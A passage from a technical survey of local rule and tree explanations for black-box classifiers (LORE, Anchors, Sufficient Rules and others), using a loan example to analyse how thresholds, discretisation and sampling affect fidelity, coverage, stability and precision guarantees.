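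The paper states that the neighbourhoods are balanced, but its figures for German credit contradict this. LOREsa's rules covered 87% of the neighbours on this dataset with 100% precision, so at least 87% of the neighbours had the same label as x.

Explanations also took a long time, at 316 seconds on average. Most of this goes into the genetic searches, which could run in parallel.

### Recent work on local trees

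Later methods keep the local tree but change other parts. Fuzzy-LORE lets conditions hold to a degree, and LUX allows slanted splits. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) also looks for counterfactual rules with the fewest changed conditions, but it considers only rules that hold for similar training examples with the other prediction. It returns those examples with the rules, so the reader knows that each rule describes at least one real case.

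*ReasonX* (2026) lets users add constraints that link several features and then finds the closest point that satisfies both the constraints and a path to the other label. It therefore accounts for the size of a change, which LORE's count of conditions does not.

Its experiments also show that a local tree can have high fidelity without being useful for counterfactuals. On a German credit dataset, local trees with at most three levels had a fidelity of 0.952 but produced a counterfactual rule for only 65% of inputs. According to the paper, some neighbourhoods were too narrow to cross the decision boundary. If all the neighbours have the same label, a tree with a single leaf imitates the black box perfectly but contains no path to a different label. LORE searches separately for inputs with the other label to prevent this.

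## Why does a threshold lose fidelity when a feature varies smoothly?

TREPAN, RuleFit, Anchors and LORE find their cut-points in different ways, but all produce conditions that switch abruptly, while the score behind a prediction often changes gradually. A threshold can therefore mislabel some inputs and hide how the score varies among those it labels correctly. With one feature, a well-placed cut-point avoids the wrong labels but still hides this variation. When several features can compensate for each other, a short rule also mislabels some inputs.

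### One feature: the label and the score

Suppose a lender looks only at income, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and approves anyone above 0.4. The rule "if income is over 0.4, approve; otherwise refuse" has a fidelity of 100%, however smoothly the underlying score rises. With a cut-point of 0.5, the rule wrongly refuses everyone between 0.4 and 0.5, or a tenth of applicants. A misplaced cut-point errs on exactly the inputs between it and the true one, so the loss of fidelity depends on how many inputs lie there. If half of all applicants had incomes between 0.4 and 0.5, the same rule would wrongly refuse half of all applicants. If a method can cut only at quartiles, the true cut-point can lie midway between two of them, so the method may have to mislabel up to an eighth of the data.

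Coarse cut-points can also mislead people about which features matter. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) lists all the decision trees that perform nearly as well as the best one. It shows that a search can miss many of these trees and some important features if continuous features are divided coarsely beforehand.

Even a perfect cut-point doesn't show how steeply the score changes. Imagine two lenders whose approval probability passes 50% at an income of 0.4. For the first, it rises from 1% to 99% between incomes of 0.39 and 0.41. For the second, it rises from 40% to 60% over the whole income range. Both get the same rule, but an applicant with an income of 0.45 is almost certain to be approved by the first lender and has only slightly better than an even chance with the second.

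More steps recover some of this information. Suppose the score equals income, and we approximate it with k equal steps, each predicting the average score within it. The largest error is half the width of a step:

largest error = 1/(2k)

The variance of a uniform variable is its squared range divided by 12. That gives 1/12 for the score as a whole and 1/(12k²) within a step, so

share of variance explained = 1 − 1/k²

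Two steps explain 75% of the variance, four explain 93.75% and ten explain 99%. The largest error falls more slowly, from 0.25 to 0.125 to 0.05. However many steps there are, the slope within each is zero, so someone who asks how much a small raise would help learns either that it makes no difference or that it lifts them a whole step.

### What statisticians know about splitting a variable

Statisticians call dividing a continuous variable into two groups dichotomising, and have long objected to it. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) accept that doctors need labels such as "hypertensive", but argue that statistical analysis doesn't need the groups and loses information by using them. The 2012 guidance *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* adds that this loss is greatest with two categories. According to the 2020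 review *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, two groups also make it impossible to detect a non-linear relationship. For example, if a model gives high risk scores to the youngest and oldest patients and low scores to those in between, the average scores above and below the median age can be equal, so that age seems not to matter.

Gelman and Park's *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* (2008) calculates how much precision is lost by grouping a predictor's values when the true relationship is a straight line. It compares the slope estimated from group averages with the slope from an ordinary regression. For a uniform variable, comparing the upper half with the lower half is 75% efficient, so it needs four observations to match the precision a regression gets from three. Comparing the upper third with the lower third is 89% efficient. These figures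 match 1 − 1/k² for k = 2 and k = 3 steps, because the efficiency here equals the share of the variable's variance that the groups capture.

Thresholds do worse with other distributions. Gelman and Park report 63% for halves of a normal variable and 49% for halves of a Laplace variable, which has longer tails. Choosing the best size for the two outer groups raises these to 81% and 74%. *Checking assumptions* gives nearly the same figure for halves of a normal variable, reporting that a split at the median loses as much power as discarding 36% of the data. Real incomes have a long tail, so the uniform distribution in the loan example probably makes thresholds look better than they would on real data.

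Gary McClelland objects, in a message that Gelman (2015) quotes in *gary mcclelland agrees with me*, that splitting a variable also increases the unexplained variation in the outcome. On this view, the efficiencies hold only if the variable and the outcome are uncorrelated. The objection doesn't seem to affect the slope that Gelman and Park analyse, because their formula also uses the average of the variable within each group. But it does apply when someone sees only the groups, as the reader of a rule does. It is especially relevant to black boxes because a score that depends only on income has no random noise, so all the unexplained variation comes from replacing income with steps.

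*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a 2026 case study from coronary care, argues that thresholds fixed in advance on clinical grounds can be a reasonable compromise when a dataset contains few outcome events, because a continuous model may then be unstable. This is a good argument for a small clinical dataset but a weak one for explaining a black box, because the black box can label as many generated inputs as needed.

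### Two features: the largest exact box

In the two-feature loan example, the classifier approves when income plus savings exceeds 1. A box for approvals needs only lower limits, since more income or savings never hurts an applicant. The candidates are therefore rules of the form "if income is over a and savings are over b, approve". The applicants with the lowest scores sit at the corner (a, b), so precision is 1 only if a + b is at least 1. The coverage is

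(1 − a) × (1 − b)

The two factors add up to at most 1, so their product is largest when both are 0.5. This gives a = b = 0.5, the two-condition rule with a coverage of 0.25. The classifier approves half of all applicants, so even the largest exact box leaves out half of the approvals.

Adding boxes can cover more of the approvals, but coverage grows slowly. A set of n exact rules can cover at most n/(n + 1) of the approvals. Three rules can cover 75%, nine can cover 90%, and it takes 99 to cover 99%.

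A local method's box must also contain the applicant, which can make it much smaller. The earlier applicant with income 0.6 and savings 0.45 qualifies by 0.05 and has an exact rule that covers 24% of applicants. Someone with income 0.98 and savings 0.12 qualifies by more, 0.10, but their rule can't require savings above 0.12. It therefore has to require an income of at least 0.88, and it covers only 10.6% of applicants.

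The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose there are d independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the classifier approves when their sum exceeds d/2. By the same reasoning, the side lengths of an exact box can add up to at most d/2, and their product is largest when each is 1/2:

largest coverage at precision 1 = (1/2)^d

This is 3.1% for five features and 0.1% for ten, although the classifier still approves half of all applicants.

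Dropping conditions to shorten the rule reduces its coverage further. A rule that omits a feature must hold even when that feature takes its lowest possible value, so the thresholds on the other features have to be higher. With five features, the best exact rule with four conditions covers 2.0%, and the best with three covers 0.5%. An exact rule needs at least three conditions, because two features can't add up to more than 2 and the total has to exceed 2.5.

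These figures assume that all features matter equally and vary independently. If savings count only a fifth as much as income, and the classifier approves when income + 0.2 × savings exceeds 0.6, then everyone who meets the rule "income over 0.6" is approved, and the rule covers 80% of approvals. Correlation can also help, as in the earlier case where every applicant's savings equal their income, so one condition is enough. The powers of two are therefore a concern for scores that combine small contributions from many separate features.

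Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, study a more general form of the same object. They define the largest box around an input in which an explanation matches the black box on at least a given share of the volume, and remark that with 10 to 30 features this box covers only a tiny portion of the input space. They also show that finding it, even approximately, can take on the order of "d choose d/2" queries, where d is the number of features. That is only 252 queries for ten features but 155 million for 30. In practice, a method may therefore return a box much smaller than the largest one that qualifies.

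### What a few errors buy

Coverage improves if the rule may be wrong occasionally. Take the rule "if income is over a and savings are over a, approve", with a below 0.5, and call the side of its box w = 1 − a. The classifier refuses the applicants in the box whose income and savings add up to less than 1. They form a triangle at the lower corner, with two sides of length 2w − 1. If e is the share of errors that we tolerate, then

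(2w − 1)² / (2w²) = e

and solving for w gives

coverage = w² = 1 / (2 − √(2e))²

Unequal cut-points can't improve on this, because a box with the same area but unequal sides has a larger triangle of refusals. At a precision of 0.95, the best box has both cut-points at about 0.41 and covers 0.353 of applicants. At a precision of 0.90, it has both at about 0.36 and covers 0.415. The single-condition rule "income over 0.9" also has a precision of 0.95 but covers only a tenth of applicants.

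The gain is much larger with more features. The table shows the coverage of a box with the same cut-point on every feature for the classifier that approves when the sum of the features exceeds d/2.

| Features | Precision 1 | Precision 0.95 | Precision 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 7.2% | 12% |

With ten features, allowing one error in 20 raises coverage more than seventyfold, because the box's errors occur near its lower corner, where all ten values are low at once, and very few applicants are there. But the rule still has ten conditions and misses most of the approvals.

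The average precision does not show where the errors are. In the two-feature box with a precision of 0.95, every error falls among applicants whose income and savings are both between 0.41 and 0.59. They make up a tenth of the people in the box. The classifier refuses half of them and approves everyone else in the box. If both values are between 0.41 and 0.50, it refuses every applicant, although all of them satisfy a rule that concludes "approve" with 95% precision. An applicant in this corner who takes that figure as their own chance of approval will be badly wrong.

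### How many leaves does a slanted boundary need?

A global tree has to label every applicant, including the difficult ones. It can approximate the diagonal boundary by dividing income into k strips of equal width and splitting each strip once on savings, at the savings value where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. Each strip then has one leaf for approvals and one for refusals, for a total of 2k leaves. *Proper decision trees* (2025), a theoretical treatment of optimal trees, calls such a structure "staircase-like".

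In each strip, the tree is wrong on two small triangles, one on either side of the middle. Both have a base and a height of 1/(2k), so their areas add up to 1/(4k²). Over k strips, this gives

fidelity = 1 − 1/(4k)

Five strips, or ten leaves, reach 95%. It takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves, to reach 99%. (The RuleFit comparison needed only half as many rules because "otherwise refuse" took care of the refusals.)

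No tree with one-feature tests and the same number of leaves has a lower error than the staircase. Suppose a leaf contains a piece of the diagonal with horizontal width v. Because the leaf is a box, it contains the whole square around that piece. The classifier approves half of this square and refuses the other half, so either label for the leaf is wrong on an area of at least v²/2. The widths add up to 1 over all leaves, and the sum of these areas is smallest when the widths are equal. The total error with L leaves is therefore at least 1/(2L), which the staircase achieves with L = 2k.

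With a third feature, the tree needs many more leaves. If the classifier approves when three values sum to more than 1.5, the strips become columns on a grid of two features, and the tree splits each column on the third feature where necessary. It then needs about 42 leaves to reach 95% fidelity and about 960 to reach 99%.

The jumps in the five-strip staircase can also separate applicants who are nearly identical. Take two applicants with savings of 0.45 and incomes of 0.59 and 0.61. The classifier gives them scores of 0.04 and 0.06 and approves both. The tree refuses the first, whose income falls in the strip between 0.4 and 0.6, where it requires savings above 0.5. It approves the second, who falls in the next strip, where 0.3 is enough. The tree also groups applicants whose scores are far apart. An applicant with income 0.41 and savings 0.52 shares a leaf with one who has income 0.59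 and savings 0.98. Their scores are −0.07 and 0.57, so the classifier refuses the first, but the tree approves both.

### Results for trees in general

The loan example is deliberately simple, but published theory points the same way. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, study trees that predict a number, using the average outcome in each leaf. They prove that if the true outcome is a weighted sum of independent features, every box leaves some of the variance unexplained, and they bound the number of boxes needed to reduce it. For the plain sum of s features, each uniform between 0 and 1, their bound implies that a mean squared error of D requires

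number of leaves ≥ (s / (2πe · D))^(s/2)

where e is the base of natural logarithms. With two features, halving the squared error doubles the minimum number of leaves. With ten features, it multiplies the minimum by 32. To explain 75% of the variance in a sum of ten features, one could split each feature once at 0.5, which gives 1,024 leaves. By this bound, no tree can manage with fewer than 176.

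Tan and colleagues also show that trees learn such sums slowly from noisy data. With ten relevant features, their lower bound on the error halves only when the data grows 64-fold. They attribute this to each leaf's prediction using only the data in that leaf, not to the greedy choice of splits, so searching harder for the best tree wouldn't solve it. One remedy they suggest is to combine trees with linear terms, as RuleFit does. For a surrogate such as TREPAN, which generates its own data, the number of leaves is the bigger problem.

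Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask how deep a tree must be to match a given classifier when it can use only certain tests. They require the match to be possible for any distribution of inputs. For simple families of tests, including thresholds on a fixed number of features, they prove that only three outcomes exist, and the loan classifier can illustrate all of them:

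- If the tree can test only income, some errors are unavoidable. For uniform applicants, fidelity never exceeds 75%, however many cut-points the tree uses.
- If the tree can test income and savings separately, it can get as close to the classifier as one likes for any given population, but no fixed depth is enough for all populations.
- If the tree can test whether income plus savings exceeds 1, a single test is always enough.

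Depth has no limit in the second case because applicants can be lined up along the diagonal, alternating between just above it and just below it. Any box then contains an unbroken run of them, and the classifier approves about half of each long run, so a tree with few leaves does hardly better than guessing. Surprisingly, the theorem leaves nothing between the second and third outcomes. A classifier either has trees of one fixed depth that work for every population and every desired accuracy, or it has no guaranteed depth.

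This is a worst case, and real applicants aren't distributed to maximize a tree's errors. If nobody's income and savings add up to between 0.9 and 1.1, the staircase with ten leaves labels everyone correctly, because all its errors lie in that band. Bressan and colleagues make the same point with a disc. If no inputs lie within a margin around its edge, a tree of fixed depth can separate the inside from the outside using slanted cuts. Fidelity therefore depends on how many inputs are close to the boundary, as well as on the boundary's shape.

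Linear formulas in the leaves fix part of the problem. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) tested four algorithms that grow such trees: SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. In one simulation, the outcome was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, with each feature uniform between −1 and 1. Because of the product, the effect of x₂ changes smoothly with x₃, which a linear formula can't express. The black box was a regression model that included this product. SLIM explained 96.5% of the variance in the black box's predictions with about two leaves, and 99.95% with about 16.

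The formula for equal steps predicts these results almost exactly. A single linear formula explains 85% of the variance in this example, and k equal divisions should shrink the remaining 15% by a factor of k², which gives 96.25% explained for two leaves and 99.94% for 16. Two leaves may well be enough for a reader who wants the overall picture. But Herbinger and colleagues conclude that modeling smooth interactions well often takes many splits, which makes the trees hard to interpret, and they recommend considering other kinds of models for such data.

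Another way to measure how much thresholds lengthen an explanation is to translate fuzzy rules into crisp rules that make exactly the same predictions. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) do this in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*. They show that N fuzzy rules can require up to N × 2^(N−1) crisp ones, which is 12 for three rules and 5,120 for ten. They expect far fewer in practice, and their worked example turns three fuzzy rules into six crisp ones. Some of those six aren't plain boxes, because they apply only if one fuzzy condition holds to a higher degree than another. Replacing them with boxes would either take more rules or lose some fidelity.

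### When crisp rules lose nothing

If the black box is a small tree with one-feature tests, a surrogate with the same cut-points can reproduce it exactly, including its score, because the score is constant within each leaf. Random forests and boosted trees also use such tests, but they combine hundreds of trees whose cut-points differ slightly. The combined score can have so many small steps that it is nearly smooth, and an exact list of the regions where it is constant would be far too long to read.

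Yes-or-no features are a partial exception. They have no values between 0 and 1 where a cut-point could be misplaced, and a tree with enough leaves can always match the black box exactly. But features can still compensate for each other. If a score counts how many of ten conditions hold, changing any one of them changes the score, so a tree with one-feature tests needs all 1,024 possible leaves to reproduce it. (TREPAN's m-of-n tests avoid much of this cost.)

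Crisp rules are also ideal when the black box has learned a real cut-off, such as a minimum age for borrowing or an income limit for a subsidy. A smooth explanation would be misleading in these cases because it would imply that an applicant one day short of the minimum age almost qualifies.

Herbinger and colleagues also simulated this situation. In their second scenario, the effect of one feature depends on a yes-or-no feature and on whether another feature is above its mean, so four regions, each with its own linear formula, describe the outcome completely. With boosted trees as the black box, SLIM and GUIDE produced trees with exactly four leaves in all 100 runs at one common setting. MOB and CTree usually split on the feature whose effect was changing, instead of the features that changed it. They needed many more leaves, the number varied widely from run to run, and their fidelity was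 still lower.

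## Where do the cut-points come from, and how stable are the rules?

Precision and coverage determine the cut-points of the best boxes in the two-feature loan example. Anchors, however, first divides each continuous feature into intervals (discretisation), then searches for a rule using only those cut-points. Seldon's reference page for Alibi's version of Anchors, *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, lists the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data as the default cut-points. Users can choose other percentiles, but the same cut-points then apply to every explanation.

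### What quartiles cost

In the loan example, the quartiles of both features are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A rule with cut-points a for income and b for savings again covers (1 − a)(1 − b) of applicants, and if a + b is below 1, the classifier refuses a triangle of them with area (1 − a − b)²/2. With quartiles, only a few rules are worth considering:

| Rule for approval | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
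| Income over 0.5, savings over 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Income over 0.25, savings over 0.75 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Income over 0.25, savings over 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.917 |
| Savings over 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Income over 0.25, savings over 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.778 |

At a precision target of 0.95, the best rule with quartile cut-points covers 0.25 of applicants, compared with 0.353 when the cut-points can be anywhere. At 0.90 the loss is smaller, with coverage of 0.375 instead of 0.415. A finer grid doesn't always help. Deciles raise the coverage at 0.95 to 0.30 but lower it at 0.90 to 0.36, because the 25th percentile is not a decile.

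With quartiles, some applicants have no acceptable rule. For the applicant with income 0.6 and savings 0.45, there is an exact rule that covers 24% of applicants, but the most precise quartile rule that includes this person, "income over 0.5 and savings over 0.25", has a precision of 0.917. A quarter of all applicants have the same problem, because the diagonal boundary crosses four of the 16 cells in the quartile grid. With deciles, every applicant in this example has a rule with a precision of at least 0.95.

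Quantiles also don't depend on the black box. If more than three-quarters of people have no capital gains, all three quartiles are zero. A rule can then only separate people with gains from people without, even if the black box's prediction changes at 3,000 dollars.

### Choosing cut-points from labels

Supervised discretisation uses labels to decide where to cut. Anchors already had an option that chose intervals to minimise the entropy, or uncertainty, of the black box's labels. Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2020), in *Improving Anchor-based Explanations*, replaced it with a method that Fayyad and Irani published in 1993, based on the principle of minimum description length. The method repeatedly looks for the cut with the highest information gain and accepts it only if

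information gain > (log₂(N − 1) + Δ) / N

where N is the number of inputs in the interval and Δ is a small correction, about 4 in the loan example. The right-hand side is the cost of describing the extra cut, so the method stops when another interval would no longer pay for itself.

This works well when a feature has a clear switching point. But in the loan example, the approval rate rises steadily with income, and the number of cuts depends mostly on the amount of data. With 1,000 labelled applicants in typical proportions, the method cuts income at about 0.21, 0.5 and 0.79. With 10,000, it makes seven cuts. The three cuts are no better than quartiles at a target of 0.95. They are slightly worse at 0.90, where the rule "income over 0.21 and savings over 0.5" narrowly misses the target and coverage falls back to 0.25.

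The method examines one feature at a time, but the best cut-point for income depends on the one for savings. An extreme case is a classifier that approves when exactly one of the two values exceeds 0.5. Neither feature predicts the decision by itself, so the method makes no cuts and Anchors has no conditions from which to build a rule. Cutting at the quartiles, which include 0.5, would allow a perfect rule.

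In the 2020 experiments, Delaunay and colleagues compared five ways of choosing cut-points on three artificial datasets and two real ones. They scored each anchor by the harmonic mean of its precision and its normalised coverage, which is coverage divided by the share of inputs with the rule's label. The table gives the results for a neural network.

| Dataset | Score: quartiles / deciles / entropy / description length / k-means | Conditions: same order |
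|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.85 / 0.84 / 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Circles | 0.46 / 0.43 / 0.77 / 0.87 / 0.45 | 3.7 / 4.8 / 3.7 / 2.4 / 8.1 |
| Moons | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.70 / 0.60 | 2.5 / 2.0 / 2.7 / 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Titanic | 0.42 / 0.33 / 0.42 / 0.93 / 0.42 | 3.5 / 4.7 / 3.5 / 2.6 / 4.2 |
| Adult | 0.98 / 0.66 / 0.66 / 0.96 / 0.66 | 6.7 / 8.3 / 8.5 / 7.3 / 9.0 |

(K-means groups nearby values without using labels. Its 8.1 conditions on Circles must include redundant ones, because a box on two features needs at most four cut-points.)

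Minimum description length had the best average rank, but its large advantage over quartiles comes from Circles and Titanic. On Adult, quartiles scored 0.98 for all four black boxes, while minimum description length scored only about 0.66 for two of them. The Titanic scores are identical for all four black boxes, so they are effectively one result.

The cut-points also depend on whether the method uses the true labels or the black box's predictions. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina et al., 2026) gives each continuous feature a single threshold, the one with the strongest evidence of association with the diagnosis in a chi-squared test. Using the diagnosis makes sense there because the goal is a predictive model that clinicians can calculate by hand. An explanation of a black box would have to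 use the black box's predictions instead, because thresholds chosen from the diagnoses would describe the disease and not the model.

Other methods, like TREPAN and LORE, don't divide continuous features into bins beforehand. *MAIRE* (2020) presents another rule extractor and includes experiments on tabular data without discretisation. Those experiments ran only the new method, so they don't show whether it would still beat Anchors in that setting.

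### Sufficient Rules

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules for explaining any classifier*, first choose the features for a rule and then find the intervals. For an input x and a set of features S, they define the same-decision probability:

SDP(S, x) = P(the black box gives the same label as for x, given that the features in S have the same values as in x)

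They look for the smallest S for which this probability is at least π, and suggest π = 0.9. The Sufficient Rule is then the largest box on those features that contains x and keeps the probability at or above π at every point inside it, whereas Anchors requires this only on average.

In the loan example, the classifier approves 95% of applicants with an income of 0.95, so income alone is enough for such an applicant, and the rule is "income over 0.9". For someone with income 0.6 and savings 0.6, either feature alone gives only 60% approval, so the rule needs both. Once both are known, the label is certain, and the rule's box can't contain any refusals. The largest such box is "income over 0.5 and savings over 0.5".

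Amoukou and Brunel estimate the probability with a projected random forest:

1. Fit a random forest to the data, with the black box's predictions as labels.
2. Send x down each tree. At a test on a feature outside S, follow both branches, so that x can reach several leaves.
3. Find the training inputs that reach the same leaves in the same way. The share of them with the label of x, averaged over the trees, estimates the probability.

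This procedure also produces the box. Only tests on features in S can separate x from other inputs, so in each tree, the inputs that reach the same leaves as x form a box on those features. The overlap of these boxes across all trees is a smaller box where the estimate is constant. The method then merges this box with neighbouring boxes that also meet the target. To keep the search manageable, it considers only the ten features the forest uses most, which leaves 1,024 possible sets.

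The cut-points come from the forest, and they can show where the output switches and where it varies smoothly. In a simulation with a numerical outcome, the outcome was X₃ + X₄ if X₅ was positive and X₁ + X₂ otherwise. For one input, the rule required X₅ to be above 0, X₃ to be between −3.67 and −3.58, and X₄ to be between −4.45 and −4.06. The condition on X₅ is broad because only its sign matters, while the intervals for X₃ and X₄ are narrow because changing either one changes the outcome.

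The 2021 comparison with Anchors used the datasets COMPAS (defendants), NHANES I (a health survey) and Attrition (employees who might leave a company). The results are for unseen inputs.

| Dataset | Precision: Sufficient Rules / Anchors | Coverage | Average length | Longest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.23 | 1.6 / 1.8 | 7 / 11 |
| NHANES I | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.41 / 0.31 | 1.3 / 1.8 | 7 / 16 |
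| Attrition | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 1.15 / 0.82 | 9 / 21 |

Sufficient Rules had higher coverage on every dataset with at least equal precision. Anchors had shorter rules on average for Attrition, but a mean below 1 implies that at least 18% of them were empty. Most anchors were short on the health data too: 71% had one condition, compared with 78% of Sufficient Rules. The main difference was in the extremes, where 55 of 991 anchors had more than five conditions, against four of 997 Sufficient Rules. (The paper's text gives slightly higher maximum lengths for Anchors on COMPAS and Attrition than its table does.)

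This test favours Sufficient Rules, because the black box was a random forest and the method could take its cut-points from that forest, while Anchors could only query it. A neural network with a smooth boundary would be harder for Sufficient Rules, since a forest would first have to approximate the network.

The difference was larger in a simulation where the correct answer was known. Only three of the 102 features mattered. Rules had two conditions on average for Sufficient Rules and ten for Anchors, and 48% of the features in the anchors were irrelevant, compared with 3% for Sufficient Rules. Quartile cut-points do not fully explain the difference, because one of the relevant features switched the label at 0 and its median, which is one of the cut-points, was 0.01.

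### How often do the rules change?

Amoukou and Brunel also tested stability. They took 100 inputs from each dataset, made 50 slightly noisy copies of each that kept the same prediction, and counted the different rules each method produced. Anchors produced an average of 10 on COMPAS, 6.8 on NHANES I and 14 on Attrition, while Sufficient Rules produced 1.5, 1.1 and 1.1.

The number of different rules Anchors produced varied widely. The paper reports standard deviations of 76, 139 and 58, but these must be variances, because 51 inputs can produce at most 51 different rules, and such a count can't have a standard deviation above 25. The actual standard deviations would then be about 9, 12 and 8. The anchor must have hardly changed for some inputs and had dozens of versions for others.

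Much of this variation came from random sampling in Anchors rather than from the noise. When Amoukou and Brunel repeated Anchors on exactly the same COMPAS input, it gave an average of seven different rules, because sampling makes the estimated precision of each candidate slightly different on every run. Sufficient Rules have no such randomness once the forest is trained. However, the test kept the forest fixed, so it doesn't show how much retraining the forest would change the rules.

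Sampling errors matter most when several candidates are almost equally good. For an idealised version of Anchors on text, Lopardo and colleagues prove that small errors can't change which anchor is selected if one candidate is clearly best. With a 95% target, the selection stays the same if the best anchor has a precision of at least 98.75%, every other anchor of the same length has at most 96.25%, every estimate is off by less than 1.25 percentage points, and the target is raised by the size of the largest error. When candidates are closer than this, more samples help, but the choice between exactly tied anchors remains arbitrary.

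Rules can also change because the input crosses a cut-point. Suppose the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each rises by 0.02. With quartiles, each feature has about a 6% chance of crossing a cut-point, so the chance that at least one of ten features crosses is 46%. With deciles, it is 86%. A finer grid therefore gives the rule more chances to change, though not every crossing changes it.

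This may explain part of the difference between the two methods in the noise test. Quartiles often coincide with observed values, especially when a feature takes only whole numbers. If the lowest quartile of prior offences is 0, a little noise can move a person with no offences from "at most 0" to "over 0". Trees usually cut halfway between observed values, here at 0.5, and the same noise rarely moves a person across that cut-point.

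### Many cut-points, almost the same result

Even with perfect estimates and an unchanged input, the black box may not determine a unique cut-point. In the loan example, the best rule with a precision of 0.95 has both cut-points at about 0.41, where coverage is 0.353. But the income cut-point can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.52, with the savings cut-point adjusted to match, without coverage falling below 0.339. Applicants will draw different lessons from "income over 0.30" and "income over 0.52", although the rules are almost equally good. Fixing the random seed would make the software return the same rule each time, but the choice would still be arbitrary.

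A coarse grid leaves fewer cut-points to choose from, and Heile and colleagues calculate how much this can cost. Suppose every possible cut-point has an available one nearby, with at most δ training inputs between them. Moving each cut-point in a tree of depth d to its nearest available neighbour then gives

extra mistakes ≤ (2^d − 1) × δ

because the tree has at most 2^d − 1 tests and each move sends at most δ inputs down the wrong branch. With K evenly spaced quantiles and n inputs, δ is at most n/(K + 1), rounded up. For quartiles and a tree of depth two, the bound is three-quarters of the data, which guarantees nothing. To limit the extra mistakes to 5% of 1,000 inputs, such a tree needs 62 quantiles per feature. If one instead places the cut-points so that every possible cut is within 16 inputs of one, 31 are enough.

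These are worst cases. In the loan example, the best tree of depth two cuts income at 0.5 and savings at 0.25 and 0.75. These are all quartiles, so discretisation doesn't lower the tree's fidelity, which is 87.5%. Deeper trees restricted to quartiles can't improve on this, but a tree with ten leaves and free cut-points reaches 95%.

When Heile and colleagues gradually added cut-points on eight real datasets, most of the important features that a coarse grid can miss appeared early, but the number of inputs on which the near-optimal trees disagreed took longer to settle. A coarse grid can therefore hide disagreement between equally good explanations. SIRUS gains stability by cutting only at deciles. That stability is useful to a reader, but it isn't evidence that the black box's behaviour changes at those deciles.

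### Discretisation under SHAP and LIME

More controlled evidence on discretisation comes from tests of methods that score each feature instead of producing rules. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on the Adult data, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten intervals, which had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel explained the same 120 predictions with LIME and with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and compared the changes in the explanations with those from rerunning each method on the original ages.

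Across the six settings, KernelSHAP's number for age typically changed by 2.4 to 59 times its usual variation. LIME's number changed by more than its usual variation in only two settings, both with three intervals. The ranking of features barely changed for either method, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. The forest's label changed for at most 5.8% of people, but for 45% to 94% of people, KernelSHAP's number for age changed greatly while the label stayed the same.

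Patel's results don't establish that discretisation mostly leaves the choice of features in a rule unchanged. Patel changed the ages that the forest received, so some of the movement reflects real changes in its output, whereas Anchors discretises only the explanation and still gives the black box exact values. A rule can also change more abruptly than a ranking, because a slight fall in precision can push it below its target and require another condition, even if the order of the features stays the same. And two rules can use the same features with very different cut-points, which a ranking doesn't show.

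## Can a rule be guaranteed across the whole region it covers?

As the loan example showed, a rule can have high average precision and still always be wrong in one corner of its box. Some methods offer stronger guarantees, but their rules have lower coverage, or they need many more queries or access to the model's internals.

### Three kinds of guarantee

An average guarantee, the kind Anchors aims for, limits the share of errors over the whole box. A pointwise guarantee, which Amoukou and Brunel require of their Sufficient Rules, applies the same limit to each combination of values for the features in the rule, while the other features vary. An exception-free guarantee allows no errors in the box.

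In the two-feature loan example, a rule of the form "income over a, approve" has an average precision of (1 + a)/2, but its precision just above the cut-point is only a. An average of 90% requires a cut-point of 0.8, which covers 20% of applicants, but the classifier approves only 81% of people with an income of 0.81. Guaranteeing 90% precision at every income the rule covers requires a cut-point of 0.9, which halves the coverage. No rule about income alone is without exceptions, because the classifier refuses someone with an income of 0.99 and no savings.

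The difference can be much larger when a rule has many conditions. Suppose a rule restricts ten features and has a precision of 99% for inputs spread evenly over its box. It could still be wrong for every input in a smaller box that spans 63% of the allowed range of each feature, since 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01.

A rule with a precision of 1 can still have exceptions, because precision depends on the distribution of inputs. In the earlier population where savings equal income, the rule "income over 0.5, approve" is never wrong, but the classifier would refuse someone with an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.1. A rule without exceptions has to hold for this person too, even if no such applicant exists.

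### Counting the exceptions to anchors

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked the precision that Anchors estimates from its samples against all possible inputs. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, because one can translate such a network exactly into a logical formula. They combined this formula with the anchor's conditions and a description of the valid inputs, then calculated

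precision = (inputs that satisfy the anchor and get its label) / (inputs that satisfy the anchor)

Counting the solutions of a logical formula is called model counting. Exact counts would have taken too long even for small networks, so the researchers used a program that approximates them. Its formal guarantee is loose. At the chosen settings, a count can be off by a factor of 1.8, or by more in up to a fifth of cases. However, earlier tests had found errors of only about 4%.

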